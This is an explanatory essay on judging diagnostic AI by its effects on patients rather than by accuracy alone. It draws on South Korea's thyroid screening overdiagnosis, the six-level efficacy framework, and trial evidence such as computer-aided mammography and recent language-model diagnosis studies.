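# Measuring what AI diagnosis does for patients, not only whether it is correct

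## What a diagnosis is meant to do for the patient, and what can be measured

Diagnostic AI systems take in information about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or a typed description of symptoms, and return a judgment about what the patient has or may develop. Researchers mostly evaluate these systems by comparing their answers with the right ones. But patients want a diagnosis to help them live longer, have less pain, safely skip a treatment or simply understand their condition. An evaluation can also measure whether patients get these benefits, and a system that does well on one measure can do badly on the other. The clearest large example comes from South Korea and involved ordinary ultrasound machines, not AI.

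### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea began a national cancer screening programme. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* describes a 2014 report by Ahn, Kim and Welch, which found that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen fifteenfold since 1993 while the death rate had stayed flat. *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (Jung, Park and Kang, 2025) reports 12,833 new cases and 330 deaths in Korea in 2005, and 44,798 new cases and 376 deaths in 2012. The age-adjusted death rate fell slightly over the same period, from 1.28 to 1.06 per 100,000 people.

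Most of the extra cases were very small tumours. *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients from 1999, 2005 and 2008. Tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the rise in incidence, and clinics found them mainly by screening. The median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm.

Doctors had read the scans and tissue correctly. The tumours were cancers, nearly all of the papillary type, but most would never have caused a symptom. IARC (2020), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, defines overdiagnosis as diagnosing a tumour that would not go on to cause symptoms or death in the person's lifetime. For example, diagnosing an 8 mm thyroid tumour in someone who would otherwise have died of heart failure at 85, never knowing about it, is an overdiagnosis even though the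 diagnosis is correct.

Treatment harmed many of these patients. Using national insurance data for 2006 to 2015, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* that about 93% had surgery. They also counted people who needed care, more than a month after the operation, for a paralysed vocal cord or for damage to the parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium. Each year that number equalled 14% to 21% of the number of new cases. The ASCO Post reports that roughly two thirds of patients had the more radical operation and need replacement hormone for life.

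A flat death rate does not by itself prove that the scans helped no one, because dangerous thyroid cancer may have been becoming more common while early surgery held deaths down. Some researchers have argued for a real increase in other countries, because large tumours became more common there too. The Korean data fit this explanation poorly. Park and colleagues found no rise in tumours of 30 mm or more among patients who came in with symptoms. Kang and colleagues found that the richest fifth of Koreans had the most screening and the most diagnoses, while the poorest fifth had the most deaths. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors rarely overdiagnose, higher income went with fewer cases as well as fewer deaths. After Korean doctors spoke out publicly against thyroid screening in 2014, new cases dropped to 25,576 in 2015, with no jump in deaths that year or in the three years after. No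 randomised trial has settled the matter, so the scans may have saved a few people, but too few to detect in national statistics.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) seemed to find the opposite in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*. They followed 434,228 patients and found that deaths from the disease rose from 0.76 per 1,000 person-years among those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They wondered whether doctors, now wary of overdiagnosis, had begun to overlook high-risk patients. Jung and colleagues replied that the mix of patients had changed. When doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so deaths per patient rise even if no more people die. Patients diagnosed later also had shorter follow-up, which weights their figures towards the first year, when the risk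 is highest. The national count supports this reply, with 376 deaths in 2012 and 372 in 2018. When diagnoses are rising, the same effect makes screening look better than it is, because each harmless tumour adds a survivor to the statistics.

So there are two questions to ask about any diagnosis. Is it true? And did giving it to the patient have the effect that the people who gave it intended? An AI system that read every one of those ultrasound pictures without error would have had a perfect record on truth and, on the Korean evidence, would have sent thousands of people to surgery for nothing. (AI-assisted colonoscopy raises a similar worry about small polyps.)

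### Measures of whether the output is true

Diagnostic accuracy is how often a system's output agrees with the reference standard, which is the best available determination of what the patient has. For a suspicious lump, the reference standard might be a pathologist's reading of the biopsy.

Suppose that 1,000 people have a scan and that biopsies would show cancer in 100 of them. A system flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that it flags, is 80%. It does not flag 810 of the 900 people without cancer, so its specificity, the share of people without the disease that it does not flag, is 90%. Its answers match the biopsies for 890 of the 1,000 people, or 89%. A program that printed "no cancer" for everybody would be right 90% of the time but miss every cancer. Researchers therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately and rarely rely on a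 single percentage of correct answers.

Many systems give a score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks the cut-off. Moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. If a system for detecting sepsis has an AUC of 0.85, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 85% of such pairs. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so halving every score would not change it.

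Halving the scores could matter a great deal to a doctor deciding on treatment. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated system gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a heart attack within ten years, 20% of them will have one in that time. A system that ranks patients very well but gives this same group a 10% risk will leave many of them without drugs they should have had.

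None of these measures detects overdiagnosis. In a study of thyroid ultrasound with biopsy as the reference standard, every harmless papillary tumour that the system flagged would count as a true positive and raise its sensitivity.

### Measures of what happened next

Measures of effect differ in how directly they show what happens to the patient. A process measure describes how staff gave the care, such as the number of minutes between a stroke patient's brain scan and the radiologist's report. A patient outcome is what happens to the person's survival, health, functioning or quality of life, such as whether the stroke patient can walk three months later. Only the patient knows some of this, so a patient-reported outcome uses the person's own account, collected with a tested questionnaire. An example is an anxiety score a month after a doctor mentions a spot on the lung.

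Patient outcomes often take years to appear, so researchers may measure a surrogate outcome instead, which is an early, easily measured result used in place of the outcome that matters. For example, a trial of blood pressure drugs might record blood pressure instead of strokes. Surrogates are safe to use in some cases but not in others. In Korea, the number of cancers found while still small would have been a natural surrogate for lives saved. Thyroid screening greatly increased that number, but deaths from thyroid cancer barely changed.

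The choice among these measures can determine whether a system is judged successful. Faster reports are an achievement for a radiology department, but they may not help patients if no one reads them until morning.

### The chain from output to health

An AI diagnosis can improve a patient's health only if people act on it. Suppose a system flags a routine heart tracing for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke. The doctor has to believe the flag, or at least take it seriously enough to look again, and then prescribe a blood thinner. The patient has to collect the pills and keep taking them. The drug then has to prevent a stroke that would otherwise have happened, without causing a serious bleed. If any of these steps fails, the patient is no better off for a correct result.

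Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, argue that a test's effect on patients' health depends on how accurate the test is, how much it changes management (treatment and further testing), and how well the changed management works. They also set three conditions for inferring that finding more cases does more good. First, the extra patients must face a high enough risk from the disease to warrant treatment, a condition that was not met in Korea. Second, the treatment must work about as well for them as for patients in the original treatment trials, whose disease older tests had found. Third, the gain must outweigh the harm of needless treatment among the false positives. Higher sensitivity does not guarantee any of this, because the cases that only a more sensitive test can find tend to be smaller, earlier and slower to progress.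 Their example is breast MRI, which finds spots of cancer that conventional imaging misses. Women with these findings often have more extensive surgery, and Staub and colleagues could not say whether it made them healthier.

A diagnosis can also affect patients without changing their treatment. Staub and colleagues cite studies in which scans for low back pain made doctors more confident of the diagnosis but did not change their treatment plans. In some research, patients who had scans still did slightly better, apparently because the results reassured them. A frightening result can presumably make patients do worse.

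A worked example shows how the links combine. Of 1,000 people, 100 are ill. A new system raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, so it finds 90 of them where the old one found 80, a gain of 10. Clinicians act on 70% of those findings, which leaves 7 patients. Of these, 80% follow through with treatment, which leaves 5.6. Treatment prevents a bad outcome in 20% of the people who take it. The result is

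10 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.12,

or about 1.1 bad outcomes avoided per 1,000 people.

That may well be worth having, but ten percentage points of sensitivity sounds like much more than one person in a thousand. Outcomes could also improve if clinicians acted on more of the system's findings. If they were persuaded to act on 80% of the 80 cases the old system finds, instead of 70%, that would avoid about 1.3 bad outcomes, slightly more than the better algorithm does.

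This calculation leaves out the 900 healthy people. Suppose the new system gains its sensitivity from a lower cut-off, and specificity drops from 90% to 85%. It then flags 45 more healthy people. If clinicians and patients respond to these flags as they do to the others, about 25 of these people have a treatment they do not need. If that treatment seriously harms 4% of healthy people, it causes one bad outcome, which cancels almost all of the gain. The calculation also assumes that the 10 extra patients respond to treatment like the first 80. If their disease was never going to hurt them, the 20% falls to zero and they get no benefit from treatment.

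Net benefit combines true and false positives into one number by subtracting the false positives, weighted by how harmful needless action is, from the true positives. Suppose the action is a biopsy, and a needless one does a tenth as much harm as a warranted one does good. Per 1,000 people, the old system has 80 true and 90 false positives, so it scores 80 − 9 = 71. The new one has 90 true and 135 false positives, so it scores higher, at 90 − 13.5 = 76.5. If the weight is a quarter instead, the old system scores higher, at 57.5 against 56.25. Which system is better therefore depends on how harmful a needless biopsy is, and no accuracy study can measure that. Net benefit is still an incomplete measure of health, because it counts every true positive in full, including overdiagnosed ones.

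### Six levels of efficacy

Doctors faced this problem long before AI. When CT scanners spread through American hospitals in the early 1970s, critics asked what the expensive scans did for patients, and the American College of Radiology set up a committee to find out. Fryback and Thornbury's *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (1991) gave the best-known answer two decades later. It sorted studies of medical imaging into six levels, from the machine's technical performance to its effect on society.

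Researchers have since applied the scheme to AI. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, list typical measures for each level. The *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* uses a hypothetical system for stroke care as an example, and adds a seventh level to assess whether the benefits hold at a particular hospital. The table combines the two.

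| Level | Typical measure | Example: AI that reads brain scans for stroke |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Reproducibility, error rate | The software processes CT images consistently |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | It finds blockages in the brain's large arteries |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Radiologists' performance with and without AI | Radiologists reach the diagnosis faster |
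| 4. Therapeutic | Change in treatment or follow-up tests | Surgeons remove more clots |
| 5. Patient outcome | Survival, illness, quality of life | Patients have less long-term brain damage |
| 6. Societal | Cost per year of healthy life gained | The health gain justifies the cost |

Fryback and Thornbury wrote that efficacy at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for efficacy at the levels above.

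The "not sufficient" half is well supported. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes that a test with 99% accuracy may do nothing for patients' health if no effective treatment exists. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* compared guidance from agencies that advise health systems on which tests to pay for, and found that they also consider accuracy alone insufficient. Korean thyroid screening looks like a success up to the fourth level, since the scans found real tumours, doctors believed the results and surgeons operated, but it failed at the fifth level, patient outcomes.

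The claim that each level is necessary for the next is less secure. The back pain scans seem to have helped patients (level 5) without changing their treatment (level 4), which should be impossible if the levels formed a strict ladder. A new test may also help by being quicker or less invasive than the old one, even if it is no more accurate. That seems compatible with the ladder, which requires only adequate accuracy. A benefit from reassurance is harder to reconcile with it.

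In *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009) reviewed 19 such schemes and objected to treating the levels as phases of study that every test must complete in order, like the phases of drug development. They pointed out that Fryback and Thornbury had never proposed this. They also argued that accuracy studies are "neither sufficient nor always necessary" for showing that a test helps patients. Some tests have no accepted reference standard, and others are used to choose a therapy or monitor a disease, where it may be unclear what a "correct" result would be. A trial can still show whether patients do better in these cases.

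The middle levels are awkward to measure. In 1972 and 1973, researchers at the University of Michigan asked doctors to record their diagnoses before and after seeing a urogram, an X-ray of the urinary tract. According to Lijmer and colleagues, the team had also hoped to measure the effect on treatment, but the doctors balked at writing a treatment plan for a patient who had not yet had the X-ray. Even when a test changes a doctor's mind, the change may be a mistake.

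Most published research on AI is still at the lower levels of the scale. Antonissen and colleagues searched papers published up to March 2023 for peer-reviewed evidence on 173 radiology AI products on the European market. A third of the products had none. Of the 421 papers added since an earlier review in 2020, 57% dealt with accuracy and about 24% with level 3 or above, roughly the same share as before. Even that 24% overstates the interest in patients, because it includes studies of whether radiologists read scans better with AI. Large studies of AI in breast screening have appeared since March 2023, but as of 2025 Antonissen and colleagues saw few like them in other parts of radiology.

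People hold five views on which of these measurements should be used to decide whether a diagnostic AI system is good enough. Some would judge the system by its accuracy. Others want randomised trials of patient outcomes, or estimates of the consequences before anyone uses the system, or records of what happens to patients once it is in use. A fifth group wants patients to say first what counts as a benefit. These groups disagree about whether accuracy leads to better health, whether early signs can substitute for final outcomes, and whether outcome measures can show who is responsible for a good or bad result.

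## The case for judging diagnostic AI by its accuracy

People who want to judge diagnostic AI by its accuracy accept that the purpose of diagnosis is health, but they hold developers responsible only for accuracy and other people responsible for the rest. A developer can make software better at spotting diabetic eye disease in photographs, but can't open a laser clinic, pay a patient's bus fare or lower the patient's blood sugar. The same program might save many people's sight in a city with good eye care and almost nobody's in a district with none. Supporters of this view think it would be odd to rate the program differently in the two places.

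They also argue that accuracy is more practical to measure because it takes far fewer people. In the worked example above, raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% prevented about 1.1 bad outcomes per 1,000 people. If 20 in every 1,000 people have a bad outcome under the old system, then by the standard formula a trial would need about 240,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction. Detecting the rise in sensitivity takes about 200 ill patients for each system, and fewer if both systems read the same scans. A team that already has the scans and the confirmed diagnoses can make the comparison in weeks.

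The team can also do it again when the model changes. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* lists this among the reasons why trials of tests are often impractical: by the time the trial ends, the technology has often moved on. Stored cases stay usable. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes running models from the GPT, Llama, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families through the same 304 cases. It is hard to imagine a hospital running a six-way trial of those models, let alone repeating it with every release. (American regulators reason in a similar way when they clear a new device as equivalent to one already on sale.)

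### When accuracy is enough

An obvious objection to judging diagnostic AI by its accuracy is that accurate scans in South Korea led to thousands of needless operations. Careful defenders of accuracy reply that they never meant it to be the only test. They argue that if trials have already shown that treating a disease helps, and a new test finds the same kind of patient, another trial shouldn't be needed to show the benefit.

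This is the idea behind linked evidence, in which assessors use a separate study for each step between the test and the patient's health and combine the results in a model. One study might measure sensitivity and specificity, another how often doctors change the treatment, and a third how well the treatment works. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* found that all seven agencies it examined closely prefer direct trials of health outcomes, though most warned that such trials are rare. When there is no such trial, the British, Australian and American bodies link evidence, while Germany's institute may commission new research.

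Lord, Irwig and Simes asked in 2006 when sensitivity and specificity are enough to judge a new test and when doctors need a randomised trial. Their answer depends on whether the test finds extra patients. If it is about as sensitive as the old test but safer or more specific, accuracy studies are enough, because doctors go on treating the same kind of patient as before and fewer healthy people have treatment they don't need. If it is more sensitive, doctors should wait for a treatment trial in the extra patients, unless they are satisfied that these people have the same type and range of disease as those in earlier trials, or that the treatment works about equally well across the whole range.

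*Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, by Staub, Lord and colleagues, describes evidence that could justify expecting the extra patients found by a more accurate test to respond to treatment as trial patients did. The trials may have included patients with similar disease, or found the same relative effect in mild and severe cases, or there may be a strong biological reason to expect the same response. The extra patients must also be at high enough risk to warrant treatment, and most of the Korean patients were not.

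Judging a test by its accuracy is easiest to justify when a new test gives the same results as the old one. An interviewee in The Pathologist's *quis custodiet* points out that such a test can replace its predecessor without an expensive trial.

### One disease that meets the conditions and one that does not

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, comes close to meeting the conditions. Trials in the 1970s showed that laser treatment roughly halves the risk of severe sight loss in advanced disease. Doctors recognise the disease by looking at the retina or photographs of it, and AI systems read the same sort of photograph.

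Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes have their eyes photographed and 50 have advanced disease. Human graders find 45 of them and wrongly refer 95 of the other 950 people. A new AI system finds the same 45 and wrongly refers 57. If a fifth of the 45 would lose their sight without treatment, and laser treatment prevents half of those losses, it saves the sight of four or five people under either system (45 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.5). The AI also spares 38 people an unnecessary visit to a specialist. If clinics act on the AI's results as they did on the graders', we can tell that the AI is at least as good for patients without spending years counting how many go blind.

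The argument would fail if the AI found a different 45. Two systems can have the same sensitivity and miss different people, and one of them might miss the five with the worst disease. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* explains that tuberculosis tests pick up different segments of the disease's spectrum, so a test's sensitivity depends on which segments the study included. Researchers can check for this cheaply by giving both tests to the same patients. *Comparative accuracy* recommends this paired design because it makes the two groups exactly comparable. The design also shows who would gain and who would lose from the switch.

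Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that lodges in the lungs, does not meet the conditions. Doctors used to look for it with a ventilation/perfusion scan, which compares the flow of air and blood through the lungs. CT angiography, which shows the arteries, detects milder disease. According to *Using Evidence to Combat Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, it has greatly increased the number of small clots that doctors find. Nobody is sure how much these clots matter, and doctors are debating whether many patients take blood thinners unnecessarily.

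In an invented example, the old scan finds clots in 100 of 1,000 people with symptoms, and 25 of those 100 would have a dangerous further clot if untreated. Blood thinners prevent 80% of these further clots, or 20, and cause serious bleeding in 2% of the patients treated, or 2. CT finds the same 100 people plus 30 more with small clots. If the untreated risk in these 30 is only 1%, treating them prevents 0.24 further clots and causes 0.6 serious bleeds. If a bleed is about as bad as a clot, the more sensitive test has made patients slightly worse off, even though all 30 extra diagnoses are correct and the drug prevents the same share of clots as before.

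With an untreated risk of 5%, the drug would prevent 1.2 clots for the same 0.6 bleeds, and the extra diagnoses would do good. The break-even risk is 2.5%. An accuracy study can't show whether the 30 patients' risk is above or below that, because finding out requires follow-up of people with small clots. Accuracy studies of AI systems that find still smaller clots on the same CT images have the same limitation.

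### What the strongest recent results measured

The most striking accuracy figures so far come from MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system whose results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. It makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, decide what to ask the patient and choose tests. Microsoft's earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with a short case summary and must ask for everything else. A separate "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. This is harder and more lifelike than a multiple-choice exam, where someone has already picked out the relevant facts.

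ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency admissions. Generalist doctors averaged 36.1% on the journal cases, for which they had reference materials, and 46.8% on the emergency ones. Another AI model graded the answers against the documented diagnoses. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the system's investigations cost less than the doctors'.

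These are large margins, although a hospital would normally send cases like the journal's to specialists, who might have done better than generalists. No patient took part, and the costs are estimates. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. The journal publishes puzzles that have an answer, and the emergency patients were ill enough to be in hospital. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle the many people who have nothing worse than an ordinary headache, and false alarms and overdiagnosis come from such cases. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston next plan to test how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms.

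Linked evidence is also hard to apply to a score like 83.2%. The retinopathy argument works because it concerns one disease, one treatment and a known set of trials. A general diagnostic system covers hundreds of diseases, and each needs its own chain of evidence. Two systems could both score 83% while one misses mostly untreatable conditions and the other misses infections that a week of antibiotics would cure. Developers could partly fix this by reporting accuracy separately for diseases where a correct diagnosis changes the treatment.

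Another *Science* paper, published in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave the records to an OpenAI reasoning model and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes. At triage, when the least was known, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of 76 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) for doctors. The gap is impressive for so early a stage, but a difference of nine patients is limited evidence.

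The model read only text, so it had no scans and could not see how ill anyone looked. The researchers tested it alone, not as an aid to a doctor, and these patients' care was already over. In a separate experiment, it scored 89% on decisions about managing patients, against 34% for doctors. A treatment plan affects patients more directly than a diagnosis does, but the quality of a plan on paper is still a process measure. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Today's models may well do better, and anyone who still has the 76 records could check this quickly.

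Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases with AI. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's opinion before giving their own and 43 to see it afterwards. Two doctors graded the answers for the diagnosis, the reasoning and the proposed next steps, without knowing which answers had involved AI.

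Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 75% reported for ordinary resources, such as reference works, seems to come from the second group's answers before they saw the AI. If so, their gain is a before-and-after difference, not a comparison between randomised groups. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on the summary used, which is about as well as the doctors who used it. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A doctor who abandons a correct answer because of the AI could harm a real patient, but the trial used only paper cases, so it couldn't show how often such harm would occur or how serious it would be. Everett and colleagues call the results hypothesis-generating.

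Their trial also suggests that accuracy doesn't depend on the software alone. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers used the same cases and scoring with an unmodified language model. That model did about as well on its own as the later one, but it didn't significantly improve doctors' performance. The main difference between the trials was how the software presented its opinion. The AI's supposedly independent list also depended on who went first. In a sample of cases, it included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The doctors' diagnoses had apparently influenced the list, which makes it less useful as a second opinion. Someone who judges by accuracy can account for these effects by measuring the accuracy of the doctor and the software together, but such a study is slower and can't be rerun overnight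 for each new model.

### What counts as a correct diagnosis

All these scores depend on a reference standard, and the standard can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and an expert panel recognises 90 of them but also labels 45 healthy people as ill. A perfect AI system would identify only 90 of the panel's 135 positive cases as ill, so its sensitivity measured against the panel would be 67%. A system that copied all of the panel's mistakes would score 100%. An imperfect standard is therefore most misleading when AI becomes better than the experts who set the standard. Lijmer and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2009, calling the central place of accuracy "somewhat problematic" for tests that might be better than the existing standard.

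Experts also disagree with one another. Researchers can take a majority vote or have the panel talk until it agrees, but both methods turn a doubtful case into one with a definite answer. A system that says "probably pneumonia, possibly heart failure" may then lose marks for describing the evidence correctly. (Critics of benchmarks that clinicians grade have further complaints.)

Many diagnoses are never confirmed. For example, a patient goes home from the emergency department with chest pain, the pain stops, and nobody learns what caused it. Leaving such patients out of a study makes the remaining cases easier to score but less like ordinary practice. Confirming only the positive results is worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the system flagged 80 of the 100 people with cancer and 90 people without it. If only those 170 people have a biopsy, the 20 missed cancers are not counted,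 and the system's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 80%.

Defenders have answers to some of this. *Comparative accuracy* points out that researchers choosing between two systems need not always verify every result. Patients on whom both systems agree can't favour either one, so researchers can focus on the disagreements. If no single test settles the diagnosis, a study can combine several tests with a few months of follow-up. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007) reviews a range of such methods. Follow-up includes what happened to the patient, so measuring accuracy is not entirely separate from measuring outcomes.

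Defenders of accuracy can best answer by changing what the test is supposed to find. In *Target practice*, Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011) argue that accuracy studies should use a definition of disease that matters in clinical practice. For thyroid cancer, the target could be tumours likely to cause symptoms or death, instead of any cancer that a pathologist can see. Each harmless tumour that a system flagged would then count as a false positive, and the Korean scans would have had very low specificity. On this view, the problem in Korea was only that people measured accuracy against the wrong target.

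Researchers would still have to follow patients for years to find out which tumours are dangerous, but only once for each disease. They could then test every new model against the result in weeks. To decide when existing knowledge is enough, Lord, Irwig and Bossuyt (2009), in *Using the Principles of Randomized Controlled Trial Design to Guide Test Evaluation*, suggest designing the ideal trial on paper, comparing care with the old test and care with the new one, and asking where patients' experiences would differ. If the only difference is fewer false alarms, an accuracy study is enough. If the new test would send a new kind of patient for treatment, researchers have to study those patients. This is usually necessary when developers advertise that their AI sees disease earlier than any doctor can, because the older follow-up studies contain no such patients.

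## The case for randomised trials of patient outcomes

Supporters of randomised trials want to test diagnostic AI like a new drug, by using it for a randomly chosen group of patients and seeing whether they end up healthier than the rest. They think designing an ideal trial on paper can't replace running a real one, because it's hard to predict what doctors and patients will do with an AI diagnosis.

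In *Nature Medicine* in April 2026, Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto and Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan argued for more randomised trials. According to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review, they think researchers have mostly tested algorithms on past or tightly controlled data, and that funding may reward novelty and high scores more than evidence of clinical benefit. They also call for other prospective studies, evaluation centred on patients' outcomes, monitoring of systems in use, and stronger standards for reporting and regulation.

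According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), Wiens objects that researchers often study whether clinicians find a tool helpful, but not whether patients benefit. Wiens sees great promise in AI and isn't asking hospitals to give it up. The article also cites a 2025 study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which found that about 65% of American hospitals used AI-assisted predictive tools, and that a third of those hospitals had not assessed even the tools' accuracy.

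A hospital could compare its patients before and after it installs the software, but staff and treatments also change over time. Comparing hospitals that bought the software with those that didn't can also mislead, because the buyers may be richer or better run. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the AI alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that improving clinical outcomes requires a causal approach to developing and validating AI.

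### How many devices researchers have tested this way

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for the devices' names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, looked up those trials on the American register ClinicalTrials.gov, and searched for papers that cited them.

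Of the 1,357 devices, 34 (2.5%) had a link to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results on the register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only 3 (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centred outcome. Most of the other trials measured accuracy or another surrogate. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only 3 of the 34 trials.

Abulibdeh and colleagues called a trial patient-centred only if its primary endpoint, the main result it set out to measure, directly reflected a benefit to patients. Death, major illness such as a stroke, and hospital admission qualified. So did quality of life measured with a tested questionnaire, the ability to manage daily activities, and symptoms that interfere with daily life. Sensitivity, AUC and faster workflow did not qualify, and neither did a shorter hospital stay with no link to a clinical event. The definition is strict enough to exclude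 a trial that measured deaths only as a secondary endpoint, after accuracy.

More than three devices probably have such a trial. The trial links came from summaries that manufacturers prepare for clearance, so the search could easily miss a trial that a university started later. Abulibdeh and colleagues also could not open every summary and had no access to companies' unpublished studies. But the figure of 34 is too high if "trial" means a randomised experiment, since 62% of the studies were observational and the team's breakdown lists four as retrospective.

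The list of 1,357 also includes software that cleans up scanner images, for which a trial of survival would make little sense. And the team did not count trials of devices without AI, so AI may be no worse than other medical technology in this respect. Still, if the search missed nine out of every ten patient-centred trials, only about 2% of the devices would have one. (American rules let most of these devices onto the market without such a trial.)

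### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check, spread through American clinics before anyone had tested it on a large scale in ordinary practice. Early laboratory studies reported high sensitivity on selected images, and the FDA approved the software in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

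The first large study of everyday use appeared nine years after approval. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes the study, in which Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. With the software, 32% more women came back for further tests and 20% more had a biopsy, but early detection did not clearly improve. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer.

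Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. By then the software was costing more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it.

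An English trial was more favourable to computer-aided detection. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) covers 31,057 women at three centres. Most had their mammograms read both by two people and by one person using the software. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the software found 198. Single readers with the software recalled slightly more women, 3.9% against 3.4%. If two readers find more cancers than one, as earlier research suggested, the software must have helped. This is hard to reconcile with the American results. Perhaps radiologists used the software more carefully in a trial than in a busy clinic.

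The American studies measured accuracy, not health, and they weren't randomised. The software failed even on accuracy once researchers tested it in ordinary clinics, so the episode is stronger evidence for testing software with the doctors who will use it than for measuring deaths. But Lehman and colleagues also found more cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, with the software (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms against 0.9 without it). Some of these may have been overdiagnoses, which count as successes in accuracy studies.

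### How a test-treatment trial works

A test-treatment trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without a test and follows both groups through all their later care. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* gives the example of the MRC-CUBE trial, which evaluated testing people with indigestion for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and treating those who had it.

Researchers first choose what to randomise. Randomising individual patients needs the fewest people and suits software that returns a result on one person's scan. It works less well for software that advises a doctor all day, because the doctor may learn from the advice on one patient and apply it to another who is supposed to be treated without AI. The difference between the groups then shrinks.

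Randomising clinicians avoids much of this problem. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in Kenya that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities. If colleagues share patients or discuss cases, it may be better to randomise whole clinics. With only a few clinics, though, a single unusually good one can distort the result. Software that reorders a radiology department's entire queue affects everyone in it, so researchers might switch it on and off on randomly chosen days. They would then have to decide how to handle patients who arrive on an "off" day and are still waiting on an "on" day.

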